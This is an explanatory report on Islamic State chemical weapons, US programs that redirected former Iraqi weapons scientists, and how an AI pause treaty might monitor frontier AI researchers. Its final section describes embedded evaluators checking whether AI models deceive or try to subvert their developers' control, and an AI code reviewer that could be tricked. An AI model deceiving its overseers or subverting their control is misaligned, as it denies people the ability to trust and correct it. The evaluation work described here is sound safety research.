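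Some officials first assumed the mustard gas was left over from Iraq's old stocks or stolen from Syria. Laboratory tests after an attack on Kurdish troops that August showed the group had made its own. The agent was crude and broke down quickly. Strack's employer, the analysis firm IHS Markit, used press reports and social media to record 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria over three years. UNITAD looked only at Iraq and counted at least 13. It studied most closely the March 2016 attack on the town of Taza Khurmatu, in which two children died and thousands sought treatment.

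The Islamic State made the agent itself, and its clearest link to Saddam's program was Abu Malik, whose real name was Salih al-Sabawi. According to Strack, he was a chemical weapons engineer at Muthanna and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. He then spent years in American and Iraqi prisons. HSToday reports that in the summer of 2014, soon after Abu Malik's release, the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, summoned him to a secret meeting and asked whether he could make the same weapons again.

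HSToday describes Abu Malik as a well-known official who had helped build Saddam's arsenal. Strack is more skeptical of the veterans' importance and notes that none of those killed or captured was confirmed to have been senior. He infers from the poor quality of the group's weapons that any veterans it had were probably of lower rank. This inference is not very strong, since even a senior chemist might make poor mustard gas in a hidden workshop that aircraft were hunting for. Abu Malik's age is better evidence for Strack's view. He was 52 in 2014, so he was in his late twenties when Iraq's program ended in 1991, rather young to have been one of its leaders.

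A coalition airstrike killed Abu Malik on 24 January 2015, about six months before the group's first known mustard attack. Trending News quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, saying that the threat would have been much greater had Abu Malik lived. Koblentz may be right, because Muthanna had made several nerve agents and the group is not publicly known to have made any. But nobody knows whether Abu Malik could have made one without Muthanna's equipment and staff. He may have taught the people who made the mustard agent, or they may have managed without him.

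### The geologist who bought steel

American special forces captured Suleiman al-Afari, another important figure in the program, in February 2016. In the first reports, his background sounded similar to Abu Malik's. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is the ISIS top chemical weapons engineer telling the US?* described him as a chemical and biological weapons expert who had worked under Saddam, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that he had worked in Saddam's military industry organization.

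Three years later al-Afari gave The Washington Post a different account, which Nuova Resistenza (2019), an Italian website, reposted in full. He said he was a geologist who bought equipment for the metals division of the Ministry of Industry and Minerals in Mosul and knew little about chemical weapons. A few weeks after the city fell, Islamic State officials came to his office with a list of stainless steel tanks, pipes and valves. He spent the next 15 months organizing the supply chain for mustard gas.

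Al-Afari had reason to play down his past, since he was on death row and two Kurdish officials were watching the interview. But American and Kurdish officials who had taken part in missions against the program confirmed his account of it. The early reports may also have an innocent explanation, since Saddam's military industry organization had absorbed the civilian industry ministries by 1990 and a metals buyer could have been on its payroll without working on weapons. The evidence now favors the view that he was a geologist, although it does not rule out some earlier military work.

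He did not describe himself as a believer. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* (Field, 2019) recounts that he went back to his office because his government salary had stopped. "They had become the government and we now worked for them," he said. In 2005, the ISG had worried that armed groups would hire unemployed experts one at a time. In Mosul, an armed group instead took over his employer while he still held his civilian job.

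### Veterans and ordinary staff

Al-Afari's team included chemists, a biologist and at least one technician who had worked in Saddam's weapons program. On his last visit to a production site, in February 2016, he found untrained workers doing scientists' jobs because there were too few scientists. ISIL's records show that it assigned hundreds of people to chemical weapons, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. It also advertised for scientists and technical experts, and drew recruits from countries including France, Britain and the United States. Strack writes that the recruits also included experts from Chechnya and Southeast Asia, and people who had done chemical research for earlier jihadist groups in Iraq.

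An organization with many of Saddam's chemists would probably not have been so short of scientists. The veterans who did join may still have been disproportionately useful, because one person who has run a production line can correct the mistakes of many who have not. But making mustard gas does not require great expertise, and the knowledge is widely available. The group had also gained a university, industrial chemicals, a year of relative security and a civil service that could find the right steel. Those assets probably contributed more to its success than the few known veterans did, since al-Qaeda in Iraq had wanted chemical weapons for years but, without territory, had got no further than chlorine bombs.

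A fuller answer would require the program members' work histories, most of which are not public. UNITAD identified 21 "persons of interest", some of them foreigners, and gave Iraq's judiciary a confidential report in October 2023. Its public findings do not include the number of those 21 who had worked for Saddam.

Al-Afari gave his captors the names of people in the program and the locations of its sites, and coalition aircraft bombed many of the sites. Survivors scattered with their skills, which some had learned only under the Islamic State. A Kurdish counterterrorism official who took part in al-Afari's questioning thought the survivors were in Syria, but said "we just don't know."

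## What did the programs to redirect the scientists achieve?

The State Department's program for Iraq's former weapons experts paid monthly stipends to between 120 and 140 people and helped about two dozen of them get jobs in Iraqi ministries. It started with $2 million and never received the much larger sums officials had talked about. Most of its members stayed out of work. It is harder to judge whether the program kept anyone from selling weapons skills, because armed groups and foreign governments seem to have recruited so few Iraqi experts in the first place.

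### The Soviet model

The idea came from earlier programs in the former Soviet Union. After 1991 many Soviet weapons scientists lost their pay or their jobs, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, North Korea or Iraq. The United States and other countries funded science centers in Moscow and Ukraine that gave them grants for civilian research. By late 2004, Fox News reported, the Moscow center had awarded more than $569 million to over 50,000 scientists at about 700 institutions, or roughly $11,000 each.

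The US Energy Department added its own program in 1994. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, the program was meant first to supplement weapons scientists' salaries and later to create permanent private jobs for them. To that end, the department paired the scientists' institutes with American companies.

Critics called the Moscow program "diplomatic welfare" because it had produced no commercial products. Jon Wolfsthal, who had urged Washington to recruit Iraq's scientists instead of hunting them, thought the money was well spent if it kept people at home. By that standard, paying a chemist a stipend can be a success even if the chemist does no work, whereas the critics wanted scientists to have real jobs. The Iraqi program looks much better by Wolfsthal's standard than by the critics'.

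### Why Iraq was harder

Smallwood and Liimatainen contrast Iraq with the former Soviet states, where the laboratories were still standing and their directors were still in charge, with much to gain from working with the Americans. A grant there could put people to work almost immediately. In Iraq, looters had stripped the laboratories, the occupation authorities had dismissed the senior managers, and the banks barely functioned. Many Iraqi experts wondered whether the Americans offering help had really come to arrest them, and being seen with Americans could get them killed.

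Weapons experts were also harder to identify in Iraq than in the former Soviet Union, where they had worked in isolated laboratories. Many of Iraq's had worked alongside colleagues who had nothing to do with weapons. The head of Iraq's technical colleges told the Christian Science Monitor that perhaps two people out of a staff of 200 had worked on weapons, each on a very specific part, and that he did not know which two. The dean of science at Baghdad University said that none of the scientists he knew had been capable of making such weapons, but he welcomed the program. Iraqi universities needed money whether or not they had employed a weapons expert, so the Americans could not assume that everyone who wanted to join the program belonged in it.

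The program also started late. The State Department could not approach the scientists while the Pentagon was hunting them, so it did not announce its plans until December 2003, seven months after the occupation authorities began dismissing people. Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector, told the newspaper that the effort "may be too little, too late."

### Setting up the center

In *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*, Boucher (2003) announced a two-year program to keep the scientists from working for "countries of concern" and to involve them in rebuilding Iraq. After long discussions, American officials had decided to focus more on reconstruction jobs than on research. The program would work through a new office in Baghdad, the Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry.

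The program's first projects were to include six workshops for 100 people each, smaller training seminars, and a desalination project. American scientists were also to interview Iraqi colleagues and look for weapons experts in Basra and Mosul. The workshops had room for 600 people, more than the 400 to 500 whom the State Department later identified as relevant. The extra room may have been deliberate, because the seminars and interviews were partly a way to find out who had weapons skills.

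In January 2004 a State Department official and two American scientists went to Baghdad to set up the center. They had no office and knew little about who had worked on weapons. The Pentagon and the occupation authority showed little enthusiasm for the project, and getting money into the country was slow. By the end of June they had opened an office outside the Green Zone, the fortified district where the Americans lived, and hired an Iraqi staff.

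The center left much of its recruiting to Iraqis. About a dozen of the country's most senior scientists, most with ties to the old weapons programs, formed an advisory committee that recruited and vetted candidates and reviewed their project proposals. A former head of the National Monitoring Directorate also joined the center. By June it had accepted about 40 weapons experts.

Former colleagues could recognize a weapons chemist far more easily than an American official could. But they could also favor their friends, since each place came with a stipend. Senior managers probably also knew other managers better than they knew technicians. American intelligence agencies vetted participants too, which would have made it harder for an impostor to get in, but they could not have found a technician whom nobody had nominated.

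Peter Smallwood, an ecologist, arrived as the center's first executive director in August 2004. For most of the first year, the program had only one American staff member in Baghdad, who also had other embassy duties. Smallwood spoke almost no Arabic. Once a week, he put on body armor and rode a few miles in an armored Humvee with a dozen soldiers to meet the advisory committee. It was too dangerous to visit members at home, so he could not check what they were doing there.

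Each member received what Smallwood called a "living wage" of less than $1,000 a month. Most had never used the internet, and very few had written a grant proposal, so he and his staff held workshops on both. The members then drafted proposals for civilian projects, such as repairing a university laboratory and building water treatment plants. Some wanted to restart pesticide factories, which would have used the chemists' skills well but required supervision, because Iraq had once hidden its chemical weapons program behind pesticide production.

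The director of a former missile factory had a sound plan to rehire his workers and make a household product that Iraq was importing by the hundreds of thousands. The plan faced two obstacles that neither he nor Smallwood could remove. Looters had emptied the factory, so he needed $8 million for equipment, four times the center's starting budget. The factory also still belonged to the state, and the government was not ready to discuss selling it.

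### Promised and delivered money

The amounts below come from Smallwood and Liimatainen, Hunter and Salama, and the Arms Control Association's *Did Iraqi Materials, Experts Escape?*.

| Source of money | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State Department emergency fund | $2 million | Arrived |
| Further money reported as available in late 2004 | $2 million | Unclear |
| Follow-on money from the US government | $20 million | Never arrived |
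| Iraqi reconstruction money | $37.5 million | Never reached the center |
| Occupation authority's proposed budget for redirection, 2003 to 2006 | $102 million to $113.4 million | Spending hard to trace |

In June 2004, the month it handed over power, the occupation authority created a foundation to pay for redirection projects. The Arms Control Association reported that the foundation had received $37.5 million from the Development Fund for Iraq, but Smallwood and Liimatainen write that the money never arrived. Perhaps the authority assigned it on paper and the new Iraqi government never released it. In October, a State Department official said the foundation's mission was still not "entirely defined."

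The $20 million was only ever a planned figure, though it was often presented as a budget. The Christian Science Monitor described a "two-year, $20 million program," and Jaffe, in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*, reported at least $22 million. Congress had also let the administration spend $50 million of its threat-reduction money outside the former Soviet Union, and retraining scientists in Iraq and Libya was one of the proposed uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Globalizing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2004). Smallwood and Liimatainen mention none of this money reaching the center. They say that the White House requested no new funds for the program in its first few years, partly because people thought it was already well funded. If so, announcing the money early reduced the program's chances of receiving it.

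The center had enough money to pay its members but not to do much else. At up to $1,000 a month, stipends for 116 members would have cost up to $1.4 million a year, out of a $2 million grant that also covered other work. The grant came to about $17,000 per member, more than the roughly $14,000 per person that the post-Soviet program spent between 1994 and 2002, but the Soviet scientists already had laboratories to work in.

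### How many scientists found work?

By the summer of 2005 the center had more than 120 members. Iraqi ministries had hired two dozen for their technical skills and universities had hired a few more, so about one in five had found a job. None of the large projects had received funding. Many members were too frightened to look for work and preferred to live inconspicuously on their stipends.

The State Department described this more favorably. In January 2005 its spokesman said the program had successfully employed some 120 scientists in other fields, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). The program had almost exactly that many members, so he was apparently counting everyone who received a stipend as employed.

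Kerr reported that in October 2004 the department claimed to have engaged the "overwhelming majority" of some 400 to 500 relevant Iraqis. That claim is even harder to defend, because the center had 116 members a few weeks later. The U.S. State Department's *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), a leaked secret cable, gives a better count. The department had engaged just over 140 people since 2003, about a third of those on the list, and almost all of them through the center.

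The 400 to 500 also included only people the programs had identified, not anyone they had missed. 140 people would be 13 to 23 percent of the 600 to 1,100 core experts in one Iraqi official's estimate. Before the launch, the Christian Science Monitor had reported that about 120 scientists would join initially, and more than five years later the number was only about 20 higher.

### The Energy Department's projects

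The Energy Department announced a separate program in February 2004. David Kay, who had just stepped down as head of the Iraq Survey Group, said American efforts to keep weapons experts from leaving were moving "much slower" than they should, according to the Arms Control Association's *Energy Department to Aid Iraqi Scientists* (2004).

Much of the work went to Sandia National Laboratories, one of the department's weapons laboratories, and its partner, the Arab Science and Technology Foundation, a nonprofit in the United Arab Emirates. *International Initiative to Engage Iraq's Science and Technology Community* (Alnajjar, Munir and colleagues, 2004) describes a survey that the foundation carried out that winter with scientists from Arab countries, Europe and the United States, many of whom had friends in Iraq. In two visits totaling about a month, they contacted nearly 200 Iraqi scientists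 and collected more than 450 project ideas, which they refined to about 170. The most urgent needs they identified were health, water, the environment, housing and electricity.

The foundation reached more scientists in those two visits than the State Department's center signed up in five years. Its task was easier because it was surveying all of Iraqi science and did not have to identify who had worked on weapons. Colleagues and friends also introduced it to scientists, and Iraqis may have felt safer meeting Arab scientists than American officials.

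By May 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure, radioactive contamination in Baghdad's watershed and wheat that tolerates salty soil. Sandia officials acknowledged that most of the projects had no commercial potential. The program had been meant for the former Soviet Union, and GAO found that the department had expanded it into Iraq without explicit authorization from Congress. A senior official said the department had widened the program to keep it relevant.

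The Iraqi projects were failing to meet the program's goal of creating lasting private jobs. That goal made little sense in Baghdad in 2007, though, and a scientist there could at least do a year of paid research on wheat. Smallwood and Liimatainen add that the program took years to start and that critics accused it of spending too much in the United States. GAO found that 97 percent of the money for the program's work in Libya had gone to American laboratories, but its account of the Iraqi projects gives no such breakdown. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told United Press International that the department should have expanded into Iraq and Libya faster and on a larger scale.

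The projects continued after the State Department's center closed. *Middle East & North Africa Science & Technology Engagement Program* (Betsill, 2011), a Sandia presentation, lists dozens of one-year research projects costing $15,000 to $50,000 each, as well as small business projects for up to $100,000 in fields such as solar energy and fire-retardant building materials.

### How the center closed

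According to the 2009 cable, the State Department had rented the center's building so that scientists could meet, study and work there, but used it mainly to hand out stipends. The department had also been renting a villa in the Green Zone to train people and house visitors, but the villa had too little space for training, and embassy security officers had not approved it for American contractors. The villa's rent was about $216,000 a year, enough to pay for at least 18 more stipends at the 2004 rate.

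The department also relied on the Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), an American nonprofit that helps run scientific programs abroad. Smallwood and Liimatainen say it played a vital role in redirecting the Iraqis from 2004 on. The same $2 million grant funded CRDF's work with the Iraqis, although press reports had suggested that it would spend its own money. CRDF and Sandia, the two organizations with the most experience of this kind of work, helped from outside Iraq for most of the center's life. As of March 2009, both had only recently allowed their employees to work in the country.

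The department planned to end the stipends and close the center by March 2010. The wider Iraq Scientist Engagement Program, which had run the center, would pay for conferences, training and research instead. It would also admit younger scientists who had never worked on weapons but had skills that could be used in weapons work. New participants would no longer get a full intelligence check. The department expected some members to resent losing their stipends, but decided that regular payments were "no longer appropriate" however much a member had contributed.

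Smallwood and Liimatainen confirmed in 2011 that the center and the stipends no longer existed. They thought the new program was much better, with more grants and fellowships for many more people, but they also thought five years was a very long time for the experts to wait.

The Engagement Program was to lose its separate funding by 2014, leaving its work to the department's programs on biological, chemical and nuclear security. No public account seems to give the date it ended, but later spending fits the plan. In a funding notice for fiscal year 2023, the U.S. State Department directed its Iraqi work at security forces, university departments and facilities that handle dangerous chemicals or pathogens. CRDF Global, as the nonprofit is now called, won $700,000 from the Canadian government to train Iraqi universities in laboratory safety. This later work tries to secure laboratories and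 materials regardless of who works there, so it does not depend on finding the people who once worked for Saddam.

### The lessons Smallwood drew

Smallwood and Liimatainen recommend three changes for the next time a government collapses and leaves its weapons experts without work.

- **Reserve staff.** Scientists with ordinary jobs elsewhere would meet officials every few months and be ready to take leave at short notice. In 2004 the first American staff left Baghdad two months before Smallwood arrived. Relationships cooled, information and materials went missing, and the Iraqis lost confidence.
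- **A reserve budget.** Even when all goes well, an American agency waits at least 18 to 24 months for new money. The center's $2 million came quickly because it came from an emergency fund, which can hold money from one year to the next and spend it where US law would otherwise forbid aid. But that fund is meant for short jobs, such as removing nuclear material from an abandoned warehouse. The authors want a similar one for redirection, with projects moving to the regular budget within three years.
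- **One lead office.** By the end of 2003 several American programs for Iraqi scientists were planned or under way, with overlapping goals and little coordination. A single office could have told the White House and Congress how little money there really was.

Smallwood had run the center, so he had reason to blame its problems on Washington. But he also admits that most of the center's members never found work, which makes his account more credible. His strongest argument is for a reserve budget, because none of the large proposals could go ahead without money.

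However, more money would not have made Baghdad safe. By mid-2005 the UN Environment Programme had trained 150 Iraqi scientists for work such as cleaning contaminated sites, but the country was too dangerous for the clean-up to begin. A lead office could also have done harm if it had brought everything under the embassy, because the Arab foundation reached scientists through contacts the embassy did not have. The proposed office would coordinate programs across departments, which need not cause that harm.

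### Did the programs reduce proliferation?

Nobody can say how many of the center's members would have sold their skills without it, because nobody recorded the later careers of similar experts who received no help. Even with such a comparison group, the numbers would probably have been too small to show an effect.

The Iraq Survey Group knew of one scientist from the old programs who had helped insurgents or terrorists. If armed groups and foreign states recruited none of the center's 120 members, that would be weak evidence that the stipends worked, because any recruits might have come from outside the center even without any program. For illustration, if 450 experts were at risk and one would have been recruited without a program, there is about a 73 percent chance that this person would not have been a member. If five would have been recruited, there is still about a 20 percent chance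 that none would have been members.

The figure of one is also uncertain, because by late 2004 the Iraq Survey Group was interviewing only staff of the National Monitoring Directorate and prisoners at Camp Cropper. They were unlikely to know if someone had quietly approached an unemployed chemist.

Comparing members with other experts would also have overstated the program's effect, because people willing to approach an American office in 2004 were probably among the least likely to join the insurgency, with or without a stipend. Abu Malik, the chemical weapons engineer who later worked for the Islamic State, reportedly joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, while the center was open.

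The stipends could plausibly have helped people who needed money. Smallwood said he could not stop a neighboring country from offering his members ten times as much, and "only can make it easier for them to say no." The stipends would have done less for someone facing threats from insurgents, and contact with the center may have made such threats more likely. Collecting a stipend every month at least showed that a member was still in Baghdad. John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, had wanted to redirect the scientists partly to "keep tabs on their whereabouts."

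GAO's audit of the Energy Department's work in Russia and Ukraine shows why counts of scientists and jobs are not enough to judge what such programs achieved. Of 6,453 people paid through 97 projects, 54 percent had claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. One Russian institute had reported 350 new jobs, but its officials told the auditors that at most 160 people had worked there, most of them part-time. The State Department's 2009 plan to admit younger Iraqis carried a similar risk, because the number of participants could grow while the share with weapons experience fell.

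A survey of intentions would come closer to measuring the risk. According to the U.S. State Department's *Nonproliferation of WMD Expertise*, a web page on its redirection programs, 20 percent of the Russian weapons scientists who answered a 2003 survey said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq for a year or more. That figure is weak evidence of how many would have gone, since many people consider jobs they never take. Surveying the same scientists before and after they received grants, along with others who received none, could show whether the money changed their minds. This might not have worked in Baghdad, because a scientist thinking of moving to Iran would have had to admit it to a stranger from an American program.

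## How would an AI pause monitor the people who build frontier AI?

No international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and no treaty inspectors monitor the people who build it. Some researchers have proposed how an AI pause could work, and their plans include interviews and lists of experts, as in Iraq. The most complete plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers think such an AI could cause human extinction, but they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the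 political will for such a treaty.

### Why limit research as well as chips?

Companies train frontier AI on thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. The draft treaty therefore starts by restricting compute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

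Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third every year. To give the same assurance, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

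Watching chips would miss much of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of compute to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Researchers usually need far more compute to test whether an idea still works at full scale, which makes them easier to notice. Before they reach that stage, the best evidence may come from people who know about the work.

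Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organizations that declare themselves, five for checking chips and three for keeping dangerous AI and methods from spreading. The likely violators include secret government projects, known companies and isolated academics. A mechanism that works on a company may be useless against a secret project, which no one would declare.

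*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of checking how countries use thousands of AI chips over several months. It proposes six layers of verification. Three use devices attached to chips or features built into them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Countries could start using the human layers much sooner, but the paper describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. This means governments could set them up quickly, but they might not catch anyone.

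### How many people would matter?

Scher roughly estimates the number of relevant researchers at anywhere from thousands to tens of millions, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. Most of the counts behind these estimates come from the draft treaty.

| Group | Rough number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of an Amazon AI lab would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
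| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Lists of contributors to six models, adjusted upwards |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of relevant chip companies | 1 million | Company headcounts, mostly from 2023 to 2025 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and students of an online course |

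The estimates are rough. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up 2,708 listed contributors and then nearly doubling the total to allow for companies that publish no such list, including Anthropic and xAI. The lists may also include people who did little research.

The group a treaty covers would determine what inspectors could do. Two large governments could interview 30,000 people once a year, which would take about 120 interviews every working day, but they could not do the same for ten million.

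Scher expects that making the research a crime would cut the effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If 30,000 people had been doing the work, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 of them. That is at least as many as the few hundred thought to be critical today, though people working in secret would probably have less compute and fewer top colleagues.

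### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower could reveal almost any violation, including hidden chips, a banned experiment or a false declaration. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and suggests paying them. The payments would be modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This discourages invented stories because informants are paid only if the case succeeds, but it would be hard to copy if the violator were a government that paid no fine. Scher and colleagues leave rewards optional, since countries might see them as payment for betrayal.

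The draft agreement would void any confidentiality contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation. It would require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit. US law has precedents for this. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to a hundred defectors a year to the United States, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

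An anonymous channel needs little help from the country under suspicion, as long as that country's security services cannot trace the messages. Asylum needs much more help, because someone has to get the whistleblower's family across the border. The draft forbids retaliation, but a government already running a secret AI project would have little reason to comply.

Baker and colleagues point out that the success of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each member of a project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. A project with 200 people then has an 87 percent chance of being exposed, while one with ten people has about a 10 percent chance. If the government picks more loyal people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance for the 200-person project drops to 18 percent. Whistleblowing is therefore a better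 defense against a large secret project like the Manhattan Project than against a small team with a new idea.

Inspectors would also need access to the site a whistleblower named. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The other would learn something from the refusal but would not see the site.

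### Interviews and job records

Interviewers would ask researchers whether they had done banned work since the treaty took effect, and compare their answers with their colleagues' answers. The state would have to make its researchers available and let them answer freely. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at chemical facilities.

The proposals differ on the conditions for interviews. Scher and Thiergart want neutral locations and guarantees of safety. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. That government could reasonably worry that a foreign interviewer might try to recruit the researcher or draw out secrets. But a researcher with an official from their own government in the room would have much the same reason to keep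 quiet as an Iraqi scientist with a minder.

People can lie even in private. Scher suggests research into better lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of 30,000 researchers were breaking the rules, and a test flagged 80 of them but also 10 percent of the others. It would flag 3,070 people, but only about one in 38 of them would be guilty. Scher would use such results only to decide whom to investigate further. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

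The draft also calls for monitoring where people who have worked on restricted topics are now employed. It cites the Moscow science center as a precedent. Inspectors could search employment records, like those UNMOVIC requested from Iraq, for former colleagues regrouping or for a well-known researcher with no apparent job. This would depend on the state handing over accurate records, and a secret project could give its staff convincing cover jobs elsewhere.

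### Monitoring inside companies

A company that stopped frontier research could keep running its existing AI systems, so it would still have the staff and chips to start again. Scher proposes placing full-time auditors at selected companies to check that they do not restart the research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In the draft treaty, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so each country would have to admit its rival's experts to some of its most valuable companies. Auditors might notice a team that avoids explaining its work, or computer use that does not fit the company's products, but they would probably miss a team that had moved to a building they did not know about.

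Letting inspectors request meeting notes, code changes and computing records would be easier for companies to accept. But these records would be weaker evidence, because the companies would be the ones keeping them.

Signed statements would cost even less. Every so often, at least five employees from different divisions would declare that their company was neither doing nor planning banned research. The statements would not be enough to detect violations by themselves, but anyone who lied would take a personal risk, and a refusal to sign would be a warning. This requires a state willing to prosecute false statements, as the United States can when executives certify false company accounts. A company could defeat this by choosing signatories who knew nothing about the banned project. Scher thinks it would not work against a highly competent adversary.

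Monitoring software on work laptops could detect banned code, experiments or conversations as they happened. Many employers already run such software, but the state would have to let outside inspectors oversee it. Staff could evade it by using another computer, so Scher proposes controlled workplaces where they cannot bring personal devices, like the secure rooms governments use for classified material. Inspectors could also check door and network logs, as companies do to catch employees with a secret second job. None of this would stop someone from working on an idea at home. Of the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations, Scher gives controlled workplaces the lowest priority.

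Scher's first choice for these organizations is to have an AI system review their code. The reviewer could flag a new training method without showing the code to a foreign inspector. But inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Through outreach, officials would explain to researchers what the treaty bans, what the penalties are and how to report a violation. In the draft, each country's own agency would do this and would also take reports from people who stumbled on a banned discovery. Outreach would not detect violations directly, but most researchers would probably obey a clear rule, so it could prevent many violations cheaply. It would fail where the government itself was cheating, because its agency could leave out how to contact foreign inspectors.

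### What AI companies already allow

The nearest existing practice is voluntary and is meant to assess AI systems and their risks. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Outside evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six evaluators got company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

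Anthropic cannot veto the independent evaluators' reports, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), and it did so within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which inspectors in a pause would also care about. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence.

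Anthropic had been less restrictive with a review that METR wrote under older terms, redacting nothing although it could have vetoed the review. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on an internal company report. The evaluators with better access presumably saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Treaty inspectors could avoid part of this problem by reporting confidentially to governments, though Anthropic would also want to keep its secrets from rival governments.

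OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of their work concerns whether AI systems misbehave and whether the company would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception.

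The terms for talking to staff are much tighter than an inspector would want. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another term, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee would find it very hard to use this channel to expose something that managers were hiding.

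Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics told NPR that the program fell far short of that. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is useful for an outside evaluator, but a treaty inspector would need to get the answer.

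These programs are still useful practice for a pause. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that people who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Inspectors who looked only at finished models could miss banned research in the same way, since it can take place long before any model comes out.

### Objections and replies

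The most serious objection is that governments could use these tools for repression. A register of AI experts, with their jobs, messages and interview records, would help a government punish dissidents as well as treaty violators. Scher acknowledges this danger and considers whistleblower channels among the least intrusive options. The penalties could also be severe, since Scher and colleagues suggest governments might explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

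They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries would reduce abuse. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence may come soon and would concentrate power in this way. It also offers little to a researcher whose government already jails its critics, since that government would run the national part of the system. Baker and colleagues offer a more practical safeguard, which is to monitor only very large uses of compute. That would spare most researchers, but it would miss the small experiments that led others to propose limits on research.

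Monitoring software would intrude on privacy even under a well-behaved government, because it would collect personal messages along with evidence. Scher proposes automated analysis, with a person looking only when the software finds a possible violation. Inspectors would read less, but the software would collect just as much, and employees would have to trust that nobody later widened the search.

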